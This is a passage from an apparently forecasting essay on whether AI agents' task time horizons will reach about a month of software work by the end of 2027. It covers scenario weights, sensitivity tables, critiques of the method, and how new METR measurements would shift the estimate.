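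The chances of success in each row mostly reflect uncertainty about the starting level. For the horizon to reach 167 hours in time, its true value in November 2026 must have been at least 13 hours on the recent slope, or about 45 hours at the seven-month rate. If the error in Kinniment and colleagues' estimate of 27 hours has a standard deviation of one doubling, slightly less than the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, the chances are 86% on the recent slope and 23% at the seven-month rate. Most known corrections shorten the horizon, which is a reason to lower the 23% to 15%. They should also lower the 86% a little, but the possibility of faster growth offsets that.

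The next table changes one weight at a time by ten percentage points and scales the other two to fit:

| Trend | Weight | Total if the weight is 10 points lower | Total if it is 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent slope holds | 60% | 48% | 63% |
| Returns to seven months | 25% | 60% | 50% |
| Breaks | 15% | 61% | 49% |

The weight on the recent slope matters most. The other two rows rarely lead to success, so how a forecaster splits the remaining 40% between them makes little difference. Putting all of it on the seven-month row gives a total of 57%, and putting all of it on the break gives 52%. The total falls below 50% once the weight on the recent slope drops below about 53%.

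The chance of success on the recent slope is the next most important number. Lowering it from 85% to 70% reduces the total to 46%, and raising it to 95% increases the total to 61%. Raising the 2% in the last row to 10% adds only about one point.

Lunt has a good objection to this kind of calculation. He points out that *AI 2027* divided one step of its forecast into four possibilities and assigned them 15%, 25%, 30% and 30%. He suspects that people who know very little choose percentages near an equal share, and that the arithmetic afterwards only makes the guesses look rigorous. Nobody could defend the 60% weight on the recent slope here against 50% or 70% either. A weight of 40% gives a total of 40%, and a weight of 80% gives 70%. The answer is best read as somewhere in that range, but the finding about which weight matters most is firmer.

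The errors of forecasts about older technologies provide a rough check on the 55% estimate. If the September 2027 date has a standard error of six to ten months, as the records of transistors and memory chips suggest, the chance of reaching a working month by the end of 2027 is about 65% to 74%. This is higher than 55% because those errors are equally likely to move the date earlier or later, while the three rows include two ways for growth to slow and none for it to speed up.

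A fourth row could cover growth that keeps accelerating, as Cotra thinks it may if AI's contribution to research compounds. Suppose this row has a weight of 20% and a 95% chance of success. Taking the 20 points entirely from the row for the recent slope raises the total only to 57%, because that row's chance of success is already nearly as high. Taking them from all three rows in proportion raises it to 63%. *AI 2027* would imply an even higher total, since it forecasts an automated researcher in 2027 that could presumably manage a month of software work.

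Agreement between methods is weaker evidence for a forecast than it seems. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive from how much AI speeds up programmers. He put the current speed-up at a factor of 2 and the required one at 20, and expected the speed-up minus 1 to double every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in spring 2028. Estimates based on revenue and on the time horizon gave nearly the same date, and he took this as a reason for more confidence. But he had chosen the inputs for all three estimates, and all three fed the same model of AI progress. Three months later, his group moved its forecasts much earlier because of METR's report on Anthropic.

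The definition of the task can matter more than any of the weights. For precisely specified work that a computer can check easily, Cotra thought in March that agents already had horizons above 100 hours. Redwood Research expected horizons of years to decades on some such tasks by the end of 2026. For the work that OpenAI's researchers delegate, a horizon of 2.2 hours in October that doubles every five months would reach only about 16 hours by the end of 2027. The 55% estimate applies to tasks like METR's and would be far too high for a typical month of work in a software job.

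Cotra adds that people rarely spend a month on one indivisible problem, and that longer projects are usually easier to divide among colleagues. AI agents that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might therefore complete much longer projects, with some of them managing the rest. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take a person two months. METR also tries not to count easily divided work as a long task. But if managing agents well raised the chance of success in the seven-month row from 15% to 30%, the total would rise to 59%.

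New measurements should change the weights. By the end of June 2027, the horizon would be about 110 hours on the recent slope and 56 hours on the seven-month slope. Suppose METR tests the new models on its November 2026 tasks, and the error in the measured growth has a standard deviation of half a doubling. A result of 110 hours would then raise the weight on the recent slope from 60% to about 95%, and a result of 56 hours would lower it to about 23%. If METR had to change the tasks again and the error grew to a full doubling, the weight would be about 78% after a result of 110 hours and 53% after a result of 56 hours.
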